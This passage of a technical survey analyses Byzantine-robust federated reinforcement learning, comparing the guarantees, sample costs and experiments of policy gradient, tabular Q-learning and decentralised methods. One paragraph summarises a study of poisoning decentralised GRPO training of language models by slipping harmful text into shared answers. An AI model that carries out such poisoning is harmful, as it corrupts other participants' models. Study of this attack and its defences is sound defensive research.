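where ε_bias measures how far the chosen kind of policy falls short of being able to represent the best one. If ε_bias is zero, a policy with a near-zero gradient must be near the best. Otherwise even a small bias can matter, since with γ = 0.99 an ε_bias of 0.0001 allows a permanent gap of 1.

This assumption fails at the fork if the policy is a softmax, the most common choice when there are only a few actions. With a single parameter θ, the robot turns left with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and the Fisher information is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when the robot turns left half the time and about 0.01 when it does so 99% of the time. It approaches zero as the robot approaches the best policy, which is always to turn left, so no fixed μ_F works. Large neural networks also often violate the assumption because some of their parameters duplicate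 one another. The assumption does hold for some policies that draw continuous actions, such as motor forces, from a bell curve whose centre is a simple function of the state.

To come within ε of the best return, apart from the bias term, each agent needs about

(1/ε²) × log(1/ε) × (1/K + λ² log K)

runs, where λ is the constant of the server's aggregation rule. Earlier analysis of these rules had a factor of K − f, the number of honest agents, where this bound has only a logarithm. To get the improvement, Ganesh and colleagues use the fact that each contribution to an honest running average has a hard limit on its size, which follows from the limits on rewards and log-probability gradients. They formally assume only bounded variance, but bounded noise comes back in through the proof.

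With ten agents, three of them Byzantine, and minimum-diameter averaging, the last bracket is about 1.8. It is 1 for a single agent, so the bound shows no benefit from federating in this case. The bracket is 0.21 with one Byzantine agent in ten and 0.24 with ten in a hundred.

In this analysis, the trimmed mean and mean around the median have the best possible order only if the number of parameters is treated as a constant. For a policy with 5,000 parameters, λ² for the trimmed mean is 5 when 3 of 10 agents are Byzantine and 51 when 30 of 100 are, and it keeps rising until there are about 1,250 honest agents. The weakness may be in the proof rather than the rules, since Allouah and colleagues removed the same dimension factor by measuring disagreement differently.

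### How the three methods compare

In the table, ε is the squared length of the gradient for FedPG-BR and ByzPG, and the gap to the best return for Res-NHARPG, except in the last row. The table omits constants, and its last row also omits the factors for K and α.

| | FedPG-BR | ByzPG | Res-NHARPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated limit on noise | No estimate is off by more than σ | Variance at most σ² | Variance at most σ² |
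| Importance weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fisher non-degeneracy | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Server makes its own runs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Byzantine agents may change between rounds | Yes | Yes | No |
| Result | Stationary point | Stationary point | Near the best return |
| Runs per agent | (1/ε^(5/3)) (1/K^(2/3) + α^(4/3)) | (1/ε^(3/2)) (1/K + √(α/K)) | (1/ε²) log(1/ε) (1/K + λ² log K) |
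| Runs to come within ε of the best return, if Fisher non-degeneracy holds | 1/ε^(10/3) | 1/ε³ | (1/ε²) log(1/ε) |

The three entries in the seventh row measure different things, so the apparent ranking of ByzPG first and Res-NHARPG last is misleading. The last row puts them on the same scale. Under Fisher non-degeneracy and with no bias, a gap of ε corresponds to a gradient whose length is proportional to ε and whose squared length is proportional to ε². For a gap of 0.01, the formulas give about 4.6 million runs for FedPG-BR, a million for ByzPG and 46,000 for Res-NHARPG. Without Fisher non-degeneracy, only FedPG-BR and ByzPG have a guarantee.

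Another limitation of Res-NHARPG is that its analysis assumes the same agents are Byzantine throughout. As with momentum, an error in an agent's stored average fades slowly. If an attacker corrupts a robot's stored average in round 100 and then loses control of the robot, half of the error remains in round 200. ByzPG and FedPG-BR store everything that carries over between rounds on the trusted server, so a recovered robot is immediately useful again.

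### Results in experiments

Fan and colleagues tested FedPG-BR on pole balancing, spacecraft landing and half-cheetah running. They ran each experiment ten times, with three of the ten agents faulty. The faulty agents sent random vectors, took random actions, or reversed their gradients and multiplied them by 2.5. In every case, FedPG-BR performed about as well as it did with ten honest agents, and clearly better than one agent learning alone.

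On the half-cheetah task, random actions were the only attack that completely stopped the two unfiltered methods from learning. Reversed gradients also did this on the two easier tasks.

Random actions may do so much damage because an agent that ignores the policy in effect leaves out the importance weights. Suppose a robot following the policy turns left at the fork one time in a hundred, but a faulty robot turns left half the time. Each left turn gives a gradient estimate of 100 because it is so unlikely under the policy, so the faulty robot reports a gradient of about 50 when the true gradient is 1.

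These experiments don't test the theorem directly, because Fan and colleagues set δ to 0.6, far above the 1/(5KB) that the theorem allows. This makes the first filter much narrower, and the theory then guarantees only a 40% chance that all honest reports fit within the first distance. On the pole-balancing task, the agents used batches of 12 to 20 runs, but with ten agents the theorem's conditions can't be met with batches smaller than 20. The good results therefore suggest that the filter works under looser conditions than the proof requires.

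Jordan and colleagues tested ByzPG on pole balancing and spacecraft landing, with 13 agents and ten runs of each experiment. The attacks were random actions, very large random noise, and collusion between agents whose reports pulled the average towards zero. Under all three, ByzPG did nearly as well as its underlying method did without an attack. On pole balancing, an unprotected version that took plain averages did much worse under noise and collusion, but random actions barely affected it. Fan and colleagues had found that random actions on the same task stopped unprotected methods from learning. The two papers used different learning methods and step sizes, so the effect of a fault seems to depend a good deal on the method.

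Ganesh and colleagues ran each of their pole-balancing and pendulum experiments five times, with random noise, random actions and reversed gradients as the attacks. With plain averaging, both Res-NHARPG and an ordinary policy gradient method tended to fail on the pendulum and under reversed gradients. The robust rules handled random actions less well than the other two attacks. Ganesh and colleagues explain that an agent taking random actions computes its gradient correctly from bad data, so the gradient it reports may not look abnormal.

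The three papers don't compare their methods with one another. All their experiments were simulations in which at most 30% of agents were Byzantine, although the guarantees extend to just under half. Most of the attacks were also crude. Fan and colleagues tested attackers who knew their filter and reported only a slight loss in performance, but Fang and colleagues later found existing defences vulnerable to attacks designed for federated reinforcement learning.

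### Work from 2025 and 2026

More recent research has improved individual parts of these methods. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (2026) applies momentum twice. When the weight on new gradients is small, this roughly halves the variance of reports from honest participants compared with ordinary momentum. The method does not need large batches, but it applies to distributed learning in general and does not correct for changes in the data as the policy changes.

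*Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the stronger noise assumption to prove convergence for a robust method meant for self-driving vehicles. It calls the assumption "bounded variance", but its formula is the one from FedPG-BR, which allows no single estimate to be off by more than σ.

Other researchers have relaxed the requirement that all agents face the same task, though so far mostly without Byzantine agents. *On Global Convergence Rates for Federated Softmax Policy Gradient Under Heterogeneous Environments* (Labbi, Mangold and colleagues, 2026) proves that agents in different environments can learn a policy whose average return is close to the best, with a gap that depends on how much the environments differ. The result covers softmax policies, which violated Fisher non-degeneracy at the fork. *Asynchronous Policy Gradient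 Aggregation for Efficient Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also allows different environments and rewards, and lets agents report at different times, but neither paper's method protects against false reports.

*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Multi-Agent Optimization Framework for Cyber-Secure Interconnected Microgrids* (2026) applies a defence to agents that control small power grids with different equipment, and so have different sets of actions. The agents share only the part of the neural network that interprets observations, and each keeps the part that chooses actions private. The server combines updates to the shared part with a Byzantine-resilient rule. A false report can directly change only the shared part, but corrupting that part could still lead every grid to choose bad actions.

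Gradient filters do not help when agents exchange something other than gradients. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) studies decentralised training of language models with GRPO, a policy gradient method that scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. The participants share answers and each computes its own update, so an attacker can slip harmful text into the shared answers. The paper's defences check the answers and stopped up to 100% of most attacks, but they could not reliably distinguish honest long answers from needlessly long ones sent to waste the other participants' time.

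## Can methods that learn action values be protected too?

Methods that learn action values can be protected as long as the values fit in a table. Several methods can learn nearly optimal values even when some agents send false reports, and the error from those reports shrinks as the honest agents collect more data. These guarantees do not extend to neural networks.

### Q-learning and the Bellman operator

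In Q-learning, an agent keeps a table with an estimate Q(s,a) for every pair of a state and an action. The best possible values, Q*, fit together in a particular way: the value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The Bellman optimality operator, written 𝔹 here, turns this condition into a calculation that takes any table Q and produces a new one:

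(𝔹Q)(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[ max_a′ Q(s′,a′) ].

Suppose a robot in a corridor drives forward. It reaches the loading bay with probability 0.8; otherwise its wheels slip and it stays in the corridor. Driving earns no reward, γ is 0.9, and the best action currently has a value of 10 in the bay and 5 in the corridor, according to the table. The new value of driving forward is 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5) = 8.1.

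The operator leaves only the table Q* unchanged. It brings any other table closer to Q*, because each application multiplies the table's largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, a largest error of 10 falls to at most 9 after one application, at most 8.1 after two, and below 1 after 22.

The robot can't apply the operator exactly, because it doesn't know how often its wheels slip. In ordinary Q-learning it uses the one transition it has just observed. It computes r + γ max Q(s′,a′), where r is the reward, and moves the table entry part of the way towards the result. In the corridor the correct value is 8.1, but each sample is either 9 or 4.5, with a standard deviation of 1.8.

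### Why local updates help an attacker

In most federated versions of Q-learning, each agent updates its own table many times between rounds. Every update builds on earlier ones, so small differences in experience can grow. If the bay is worth 10 in one honest robot's table and 6 in another's, the same trip to the bay gives the first robot a sample of 9 and the second 5.4.

Maity and Mitra call this "drift" and point out that corrupted agents can exploit it. False reports become harder to detect as the honest ones disagree more.

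### Robust Async-Fed-Q

Their October 2026 algorithm, Robust Async-Fed-Q, prevents drift by not letting the agents update their tables at all. Each of the K agents collects T samples, divided into M epochs of n samples. One epoch goes as follows:

1. The server broadcasts the table Q, which stays frozen until the epoch ends.
2. Each honest agent explores for n steps. For every state-action pair, it averages r + γ max Q(s′,a′) over all its visits and sends the server the result. It sends 0 for a pair it did not visit.
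3. For every pair, the server combines the K reports with a trimmed mean.
4. The server moves each table entry a fraction η of the way towards the trimmed mean.

Because the table is frozen, all honest reports about the corridor are estimates of the same number, 8.1. After 100 visits, the standard deviation of a robot's report is 0.18 instead of 1.8.

The trimmed mean here differs from the one described earlier. The server randomly splits the reports into two halves and uses the first half to set a lower and an upper limit. It then replaces every value in the second half that falls outside these limits with the nearer limit, and averages that half. A false report of minus one million therefore counts only as much as the lower limit.

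### The error bound

Let p be the lowest probability with which any agent visits any pair at a given step, and R the largest possible reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error in the final table is at most of order

e₀/(KT) + R / ((1−γ)^(5/2) √(pKT)) + αR / ((1−γ)^(5/2) √(pT)),

leaving out logarithms. The first term is what remains of the initial error e₀, and it is negligible. The second is ordinary sampling noise, which falls as agents join, so the federation gets the full linear speed-up when α is zero. The third comes from the Byzantine agents and depends only on their share and on how much data each honest agent has.

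Suppose a fleet has 2,000 robots, 20 of them Byzantine, and 100 state-action pairs that every robot visits equally often. With γ = 0.9, R = 1, δ = 0.05 and T = 100 million, the second term is about 0.18 and the third about 0.035, while values in the table can be as high as 10. These figures include the logarithms but not the unstated constants. Four times as many samples would roughly halve both terms.

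Small errors in a table of action values can add up when a robot acts on them. If every entry is within e of the truth, the action with the highest estimate is at most 2e worse than the best one. Repeating such mistakes can lower the total discounted reward by up to 2e/(1−γ). With e = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, that limit is 4, although the usual loss should be much smaller.

### Why the corruption term shrinks and few rounds suffice

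After each epoch, the new largest error is at most

(1 − η(1−γ)) × (the old largest error) + η × (the server's error in estimating 𝔹Q).

Maity and Mitra set η = log(KT)/((1−γ)M), so every epoch multiplies the old error by at most 1 − log(KT)/M. After M epochs, the initial error shrinks by a factor of at least KT. Since η must be less than 1, M must be slightly larger than log(KT)/(1−γ). For the fleet of 2,000, that is about 260 rounds of communication. A hundred times as many samples would require only 46 more rounds. In earlier federated methods for this kind of sampling, the number of rounds grew in proportion to T or to K.

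The number of epochs hardly grows, so almost all the extra data makes the epochs longer. In the example, each robot visits each pair about 3,800 times per epoch, which reduces the noise in its report about 62-fold. A hidden false report can then do less damage, as with larger batches of gradients. If the agents instead reported after every sample, longer training would not bring the honest reports closer together.

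This also explains the power 5/2 in the bound. One factor of 1/(1−γ) appears because values can be as large as R/(1−γ), and a second because the server's errors accumulate over the epochs. The remaining half power comes from dividing the data among about log(KT)/(1−γ) epochs.

### How large the federation has to be

The theorem requires at least 2 log(16 T × pairs / δ) agents. With T = 100,000 samples per agent, 100 pairs and δ = 0.05, this gives 43.8, so the federation needs at least 44 agents. Collecting a thousand times as many samples per agent would raise the requirement by only about 14 agents.

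But the theorem also requires every epoch to be long enough for each honest agent to visit every pair many times, and 44 agents with 100,000 samples each do not meet this condition. With γ = 0.9, the 100,000 samples are split among about 153 epochs, which leaves six or seven visits per pair in each epoch. The theorem requires about 2,400, so each agent would need roughly 70 million samples.

The trimmed mean adds a requirement that the theorem does not state. The server sets the lower limit above a share

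ζ = 8α + (24/K) log(8 T × pairs / δ)

of the first half of the reports, and the upper limit below the same share. If ζ is more than one half, the lower limit is above the upper one and the rule makes no sense. The first part of ζ alone exceeds one half when α is greater than 1/16. The second part does so when there are fewer than about 1,020 agents, even if all of them are honest and T is only 100,000. With 5% of agents Byzantine, the minimum rises to about 5,100.

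Maity and Mitra state their result for any Byzantine share below one half, but the rule as written can tolerate only about 6%. The lower figure comes from constants in the estimator, not from a proof that learning is impossible above it, so a different trimming rule could probably do better. In the fleet of 2,000, ζ is about 0.42, so only about the middle sixth of the reports fall between the trimming limits and the result is close to a median.

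### Agents that see only part of the task

When some robots never enter the cold store, the server computes the trimmed mean for the cold store using only reports from robots that do. A majority of those robots must still be honest. The minimum numbers also apply to each such group rather than to the whole fleet, so the rule as written needs more than a thousand robots that visit the cold store.

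A company can arrange this coverage by assigning places to robots. Maity and Mitra suggest that each robot mix its normal behaviour with random exploration, so that it tries every action assigned to it. The robot must also keep returning to its assigned places, because exploration helps only in places it keeps visiting.

### Samples that depend on one another

The main theorem assumes that each sample starts from an independently drawn state, but in a real run, a robot's position depends on where it was a moment ago. Maity and Mitra handle this in the proof by having agents keep only every τ-th transition, with τ large enough that the robot's positions at consecutive kept transitions are nearly independent. The two main error terms then grow by a factor of √τ.

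The experiments suggest that this thinning is useful mainly for the proof. They simulated 1,600 agents, four of them Byzantine, moving around a ring of six states. The theory required keeping one transition in 140. When each agent had 8,400 transitions, the final error was 0.0215 if it used all of them, 0.0565 if it used every fourth and 4.98 if it used every 140th. Thinning by 140 left each agent only 60 samples for 30 epochs, so agents often had no data about a state-action pair. Independent samples gave an error of 0.0231, about the same as using every transition.

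Dependence between transitions did increase the error somewhat for the same number of retained samples. With 2,880 samples, the error was 0.0441 for consecutive transitions and 0.0362 for independent ones. Thinning nearly eliminated this difference, but each agent then had to drive 140 times as far.

### Experiments with the tabular method

The main simulations used a grid world with 100 states and 50 actions, or 5,000 state-action pairs. With plain averaging, corrupting even 0.1% of the agents made the table of action values useless. With the trimmed mean, learning remained stable, and the final error was about 0.01 with 1% of agents corrupted.

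Maity and Mitra also compared four attacks, each with five Byzantine agents among 2,000. The attackers sent extreme values, reversed the honest average, shifted their reports by one standard deviation of the honest reports, or chose the more damaging of two extreme values for each entry. All four attacks produced almost the same results.

Increasing the samples per epoch from 500 to 64,000 cut the error about tenfold, close to the factor of 11 that the theory predicts. With a fixed total number of samples, the best number of epochs was around 40. Fewer epochs gave the server too few updates, and more epochs made each report too noisy.

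Further experiments used four standard tasks from Gymnasium, a library of test environments for reinforcement learning. The Byzantine agents again chose the more damaging of two extreme values. The table shows the largest error in the final action values, averaged over 20 runs.

| Task | 1,600 agents, 0.25% Byzantine | 4,800 agents, 0.25% Byzantine | 3,200 agents, all honest | 3,200 agents, 1% Byzantine |
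|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff walking | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Frozen lake | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Taxi | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Blackjack | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Tripling the number of agents should divide the noise by about 1.7. The error fell by at least that factor in the first two tasks but by less in the other two, and in blackjack it stopped improving at 2,400 agents. The taxi results are also inconsistent, since another part of the same experiment gives an error of 0.51 for 1,600 honest agents, higher than the 0.30 with some of them corrupted.

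These tasks were easier than the problem the theorem covers, because every agent received one sample of every usable pair in each epoch and did not have to explore to find them. The share of Byzantine agents was also small, at most 16 of 1,600 and 48 of 4,800. Their number was always below the √K threshold described earlier, so it is not surprising that adding agents made up for the corruption.

Some of the grid-world tests used larger shares, up to 20% of 2,000 agents, and the method remained stable. The trimming rule as written cannot handle that many, so the simulations must have used different constants or another version of the rule.

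### Robust Fed-Q, the simpler predecessor

Earlier in 2026, Maity and Mitra published Robust Fed-Q, which uses the same frozen table and roughly the same number of rounds. It assumes a much more convenient source of data, a generative model that gives every agent a new sample of every state-action pair at every step. A good simulator could provide these samples, but a robot in a warehouse can only sample the state it is in.

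The server combines the reports with a median of means. It divides them into buckets, averages each bucket, and takes the median of the averages. It uses at least 8αK buckets, so at most one bucket in eight can contain a false report. Each bucket holds at most about 1/(8α) reports, and averaging so few reduces the noise only to about √(8α) times that of a single report. This is why the corruption term contains √α, whereas the term for Robust Async-Fed-Q contains α. When 1% of agents are Byzantine, the √α term is ten times larger, ignoring constants and logarithms.

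The guarantee for Robust Fed-Q also requires α to be below 1/16, so it does not cover the published experiment, in which 10% of the agents were corrupted. The experiment also had at most 1,000 agents, while the theorem requires about 1,300 for 50 pairs, 25,000 samples each and δ = 0.05, even if every agent is honest. The algorithm still came close to Q*, and closer with more agents, so the theorem's worst-case conditions are probably stricter than necessary.

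### Weighted-Clique and batches of unequal size

Both methods give every agent's report about a pair the same weight. That wastes information when one robot has visited an aisle 10,000 times and another only once. Weighting reports by the number of visits would be dangerous, because a Byzantine robot could claim a million visits.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, solved this problem with an estimator that they called Weighted-Clique in a 2022 preprint of the paper and COW in the final version. Each agent j reports an average and the number of samples n_j behind it. The server then does the following:

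1. It draws an interval around each average, with a half-width proportional to 1/√n_j. A robot with few visits gets a wide interval, because its average may be far off even if it is honest.
2. It finds the largest group of intervals that all share at least one point. The honest intervals very probably all contain the true mean, so they overlap.
3. It reduces the largest 2αK sample counts to the next largest one.
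4. It averages the reports in the group, weighted by these reduced counts.

Suppose one of ten robots may be Byzantine. One robot claims 10,000 visits, another 400, and the other eight 100 each. If the server weighted the robots by visits, the first would have 89% of the influence. Instead, the server reduces the two largest counts to the third largest, 100, so every robot has equal influence.

If the robot with 10,000 visits was honest, most of its data is wasted. Chen, Zhang and colleagues prove that some such loss is unavoidable. If only two robots have much data on an aisle and one of them may be sending false reports, the server cannot tell which one to trust.

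When all agents have n samples, the error is about (σ/√n)(1/√K + α), the same order that Yin and colleagues found for the trimmed mean. The new estimator has an advantage when sample counts differ. For example, suppose ten of a hundred robots are Byzantine, and thirty of the hundred have 10,000 samples each while the rest have one each. If the samples have a standard deviation of 1, the trimmed mean's error is of order 0.2 and the new estimator's is at most of order 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms.

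### Learning online and from stored records

Chen, Zhang and colleagues used the estimator in two algorithms for tasks that last a fixed number of steps. In the online one, Byzan-UCBVI, the agents keep collecting data while they learn, and the server chooses the policy they follow. The server works backwards from the last step, estimating the Bellman operator at each step from the agents' reports. It then adds the estimator's error bound to each value. This raises the values of poorly known actions the most, so the honest agents try them. Robust Async-Fed-Q has no such mechanism and relies on the agents' own behaviour to cover every state-action pair.

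The guarantee concerns regret, the total return that honest agents lose by not following the best policy from the start. Over T episodes, the average loss per honest agent and episode is of order

H² S √A × (1/√(KT) + α/√T),

where H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. Both parts vanish as T grows. The Byzantine share must be slightly below one third, because the estimator needs data from at least 2αK + 1 agents and the Byzantine ones may report no visits at all.

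An agent asks for a new round only when its number of visits to some state-action pair at some step has doubled. The server ignores requests beyond a fixed limit, so Byzantine agents can't flood it with requests. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of T, but the limit can still exceed the number of episodes. For ten robots with 100 pairs, 20 steps per episode and 100,000 episodes, the limit is 320,000 rounds.

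The offline algorithm, Byzan-PEVI, learns from stored data, such as the records of a group of hospitals. It can't try new actions, so it subtracts the error bound from its value estimates instead of adding it, which makes it avoid actions whose values are uncertain. If too few hospitals have records of a treatment in a given situation, the algorithm sets that treatment's value to zero for that situation.

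For the learned policy to compete with a given policy, the records need to cover only the situations and actions that the given policy leads to. The errors from noise and from Byzantine records shrink as the honest hospitals add data, provided the Byzantine share is again below one third. Any gap in coverage leaves an error that more records of the same kind can't remove.

| Method | How honest agents get data | Effect of Byzantine agents | Largest Byzantine share |
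|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Fed-Q | A sample of every pair at every step | Table error of order √α/√T | Below 1/16 |
| Robust Async-Fed-Q | Their own exploration | Table error of order α/√(pT) | Below 1/16 with the rule as written |
| Byzan-UCBVI | A policy chosen by the server | Average loss of order α/√T per episode | Just below 1/3 |
| Byzan-PEVI | Stored records | Loss of order α/√T, if coverage is even | Below 1/3 |

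### Was the vanishing corruption term new?

In their October 2026 paper, Maity and Mitra describe their result as the first in federated reinforcement learning to combine a linear speed-up with a corruption error that vanishes as data accumulate. The 2023 regret bound of Chen, Zhang and colleagues contradicts this claim in its general form, because it has both properties. Like the newer result, it concerns the best possible policy and not just a stationary point. Maity and Mitra do not cite it.

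Policy gradient methods had come close even earlier. In the guarantee that Fan and colleagues proved for FedPG-BR in 2021, the corruption term shrinks as the agents' batches grow, but the speed-up is less than linear. In 2024, Jordan and colleagues obtained both a shrinking corruption term and a linear speed-up for reaching a stationary point. Ganesh and colleagues obtained both that same year for reaching a policy with nearly the best return, under the additional assumptions of Res-NHARPG.

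Maity and Mitra's narrower contributions remain valid. Their guarantee for federated Q-learning covers agents that explore asynchronously, see different parts of the task, and learn from one continuous run. They also give the nearly matching lower bound described earlier.

### From tables to neural networks

A table becomes impractical when there are many states. A robot that navigates by camera may never see exactly the same image twice, so it can't average thousands of visits to one state. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network that estimates values for states it has never encountered.

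Using a network instead of a table breaks the proofs in several places. The server can correct a table's entry for the cold store without changing any other entry, but a network uses the same parameters to value many states, so a false report about the cold store can also change the value of driving down a corridor. Fitting the network to its targets can also enlarge errors, so the combined update may no longer shrink the largest error by a factor of γ. The server must also combine long vectors of parameters or gradients, and robust rules for single numbers give weaker protection when applied to such vectors.

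Deep deterministic policy gradient, a widely used deep method, trains an actor network to choose actions, such as a motor force, and a critic network to estimate their value. *Robust Reward-Free Actor-Critic for Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adapts it to agents with different, private rewards. The agents send a central controller their critics' gradients instead of their rewards, and an unknown number of agents may send malicious messages. The tabular theorems do not bound the error that these messages cause. A corrupted critic also harms the actor's training, which relies on the critic's estimates.

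Some of the ideas may still work in practice. Many deep Q-learning programs already compute their targets from a frozen copy of the network, much as Robust Async-Fed-Q freezes its table. Averaging more data before each report should also bring honest agents' reports closer together. But the tabular experiments didn't use neural networks, so new experiments would have to show how well these ideas work with them.

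Chen, Zhang and colleagues ran no experiments. They explain that realistic ones would require extending their method beyond tables. This extension would need a fast way to estimate the mean of long vectors from batches of unequal size, which they call highly nontrivial. Maity and Mitra also leave the extension beyond tables to future work.

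## What changes when there is no trusted server?

Without a trusted server, the agents have to combine the reports themselves. They also have to keep their copies of the policy close together, because a Byzantine agent can now send each of them something different. DecByzPG, which Jordan and colleagues introduced alongside ByzPG, does both. But its agents send far more messages than they would with a server, and the share of Byzantine agents they can tolerate falls from just under one half to just under one quarter.

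### Why remove the server?

A central server is a single point of failure. If it crashes, learning stops for the whole fleet. If an attacker takes it over, robust aggregation gives no protection, because the attacker controls the machine that does the aggregation and can broadcast any policy to every robot. Independent organisations, such as a group of hospitals, may also struggle to agree on one operator whom they all trust with their gradients.

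The obvious replacement for a trusted server is for every robot to act as its own server. Each robot sends its gradient to all the others, applies a robust rule to the reports it receives, and updates its own copy of the policy. If every robot received the same reports, the copies would stay identical.

Suppose a fleet has 13 robots, three of them Byzantine, and the ten honest ones report gradients of 0.55, 0.65 and so on up to 1.45 for some parameter. The Byzantine robots report −100 to robot 1 and +100 to robot 2. Robot 1 takes the median and gets 0.85, while robot 2 gets 1.15. Both are reasonable estimates of the honest average of 1, but with a step size of 0.1, the two robots' copies of the parameter are 0.03 apart after one round and could be 3 apart after a hundred.

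Once the robots' copies of the policy drift apart, the honest robots measure the gradients of different policies, which makes false reports harder to detect, as with local updates in Q-learning. Averaging the copies at the end may not produce a working policy. If one robot has learned to pass a shelf on the left and another on the right, a policy halfway between the two may drive into the shelf.

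The robots could run a protocol for the generals problem on every message, so that they all received exactly the same reports. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020) reject this in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)* because it would take too many resources for models with very many parameters. Exact agreement is also impossible if messages can arrive arbitrarily late. The paper shows that learning needs only a weaker kind of agreement.

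### Averaging agreement

Older methods for agreeing approximately on vectors require every result to lie inside the region that the honest vectors enclose. For a single number, that region is the range between the lowest and highest honest values. The requirement gets harder to meet as the number of parameters grows.

Suppose three robots each hold one corner of a triangle, and any one of them may be Byzantine. If robot 1 is Byzantine, the result must lie on the side joining the other two corners, and likewise for robots 2 and 3. No point lies on all three sides, so no result is safe in every case. Each added dimension gives the figure another corner, so the same problem arises with a larger group. For d parameters, El-Mhamdi and colleagues require K > f(d + 2), where K is the number of agents and f is the number that may be Byzantine. A policy with 5,000 parameters would need at least 5,003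 agents to tolerate one Byzantine agent.

Averaging agreement, which they introduced, drops the enclosed region and asks only that the result stay near the honest average. In the version that Jordan and colleagues use, each agent starts with a vector θ_i and ends with a vector θ̂_i after κ rounds of messages. Let Δ be the largest distance between two honest agents' starting vectors. Two conditions must hold:

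- The largest distance between two honest agents' final vectors is at most Δ/2^κ.
- The mean of the honest vectors moves by at most C × Δ, for some constant C.

The spread halves each round, while the mean moves only by a bounded amount. El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved that when agents have different data, averaging agreement is equivalent to learning without a server, so limits on either problem also apply to the other. Any averaging agreement method yields a learning method with the same constant C, and any learning method yields an averaging agreement method with nearly the same constant.

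Robots can reach averaging agreement by repeating minimum-diameter averaging. In each exchange, every robot sends its parameters to all the others, uses the rule to select a group of the vectors it receives, and adopts that group's average.

The one-quarter limit follows from comparing two honest robots. Their groups can differ in 2f places. In f of these places, each group contains an honest vector that the other left out, and two honest vectors are at most Δ apart. In the other f places, each group contains a false vector. These can be up to 2Δ apart, because each is within Δ of an honest vector that both groups share. The two averages therefore differ by at most

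3f/(K − f) × Δ.

This is less than Δ only if K > 4f, so fewer than a quarter of the robots may be Byzantine.

Close to that limit, the spread shrinks slowly. With three Byzantine robots among 13, the factor is 0.9, so guaranteeing that the spread halves takes seven exchanges. Jordan and colleagues count one exchange per halving, which is too few for this fleet. For example, if five honest robots hold 0 and five hold 1, the Byzantine robots can send 0 to one honest robot and 1 to another. The first can then end up at 0.2 and the second at 0.8, leaving 60% of the spread. The mistake changes the number of messages by a constant factor but doesn't affect the rest of the theory.

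The bound on the mean is also loose near the limit. For the same fleet, the theorem of El-Mhamdi and colleagues gives C = 6. In the earlier example, the spread after one round is 0.03, so in the worst case the agreement could move the mean by 6 × 0.03 = 0.18, enough to undo an honest step of about 0.1. Jordan and colleagues keep this error small by reducing the noise in the gradients, so the copies start out closer together.

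### One iteration of DecByzPG

Every agent k keeps its own parameters θ^(k), and all agents start from the same ones. In iteration t, each honest agent does the following:

1. It takes part in a shared random draw. With probability p, all agents use a large batch of N runs in this iteration, and otherwise a small batch of B runs. In practice they can run the same random number generator from the same seed, so they need no messages for this.
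2. It makes the runs with its own copy of the policy and estimates the gradient. After a large batch, the estimate is a plain average. After a small batch, it is the previous gradient plus an estimate of how much the gradient has changed, with the same importance weights as in ByzPG.
3. It sends the estimate to every other agent and combines the K estimates with a robust aggregation rule.
4. It takes a step in the resulting direction, which gives provisional parameters.
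5. It runs averaging agreement with the others on the provisional parameters, and the result becomes its new θ^(k).

The "previous gradient" in step 2 is the actual change in the agent's parameters over the previous iteration, divided by the step size, rather than the gradient the agent calculated. In the example, robot 1 calculates 0.85 and moves its parameter from 0 to 0.085. If the agreement then moves the parameter to 0.1, robot 1 uses 0.1/0.1 = 1 as its previous gradient. Robot 2 calculated 1.15 but also ends up near 0.1, so it uses nearly the same number. The agreement therefore brings the robots' later gradient estimates closer together, as well as their policies.

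At the end, the agents use another shared draw to pick one iteration at random, and each outputs the parameters it had then.

The guarantee covers almost all of the honest agents. The analysis uses a share ᾱ between α and one quarter, and guarantees a good policy for at least (1 − ᾱ)K agents. In a federation of 1,000 with 200 Byzantine agents and ᾱ = 0.24, that is 760 agents, so up to 40 of the 800 honest agents may end with a poor policy. A smaller ᾱ covers more honest agents but increases the constants in the bound.

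### The cost in samples

Let ε be the length of the gradient that the agents want to reach. (The earlier comparison of policy gradient methods used ε for its square.) Leaving out constants, each agent needs about

α^(3/2)/ε⁴ + α^(1/2)/(K ε⁴) + α^(1/2)/(K^(1/2) ε³) + 1/(K ε³)

runs. The last two terms are the cost of ByzPG. The terms with ε⁴ are the price of removing the server, and they vanish when no agent is Byzantine.

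In ByzPG, the trusted server samples the small batches itself, which avoids the bias of a robust aggregation rule. In DecByzPG, the agents sample them and apply the rule every time, so the bias accumulates between large batches. To limit the total bias, the theorem restricts the step size to about 1/(N√α). Higher accuracy requires a larger N, so the steps get smaller and the agents need more of them.

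The table gives the number of runs per agent for ε = 0.01, again without constants.

| Agents | Three Byzantine agents | 23% Byzantine agents |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 15 million | 15 million |
| 130 | 490,000 | 11.5 million |
| 1,300 | 17,000 | 11.1 million |

Federating continues to provide a large speed-up only if the share of Byzantine agents shrinks as the federation grows. This happens when their number stays at three, and the number of runs each agent needs then falls steeply. If their share stays at 23%, a hundredfold increase in agents reduces the runs each agent needs by only a quarter.

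Jordan and colleagues point out that, for a fixed share of Byzantine agents, the number of runs needed is of order 1/ε⁴, the same as for a single agent using a plain policy gradient method. That would be 100 million runs here. But a single agent could also use DecByzPG's noise reduction. The formula with K = 1 and α = 0 then gives 1/ε³, or one million runs, far fewer than the 11 to 15 million in the last column. By this measure, even a very large federation is better than learning alone only if less than about 4.6% of its agents are Byzantine. The formula is an upper bound without constants, so the true threshold may be higher, and the experiments suggest that it is.

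### The cost in messages

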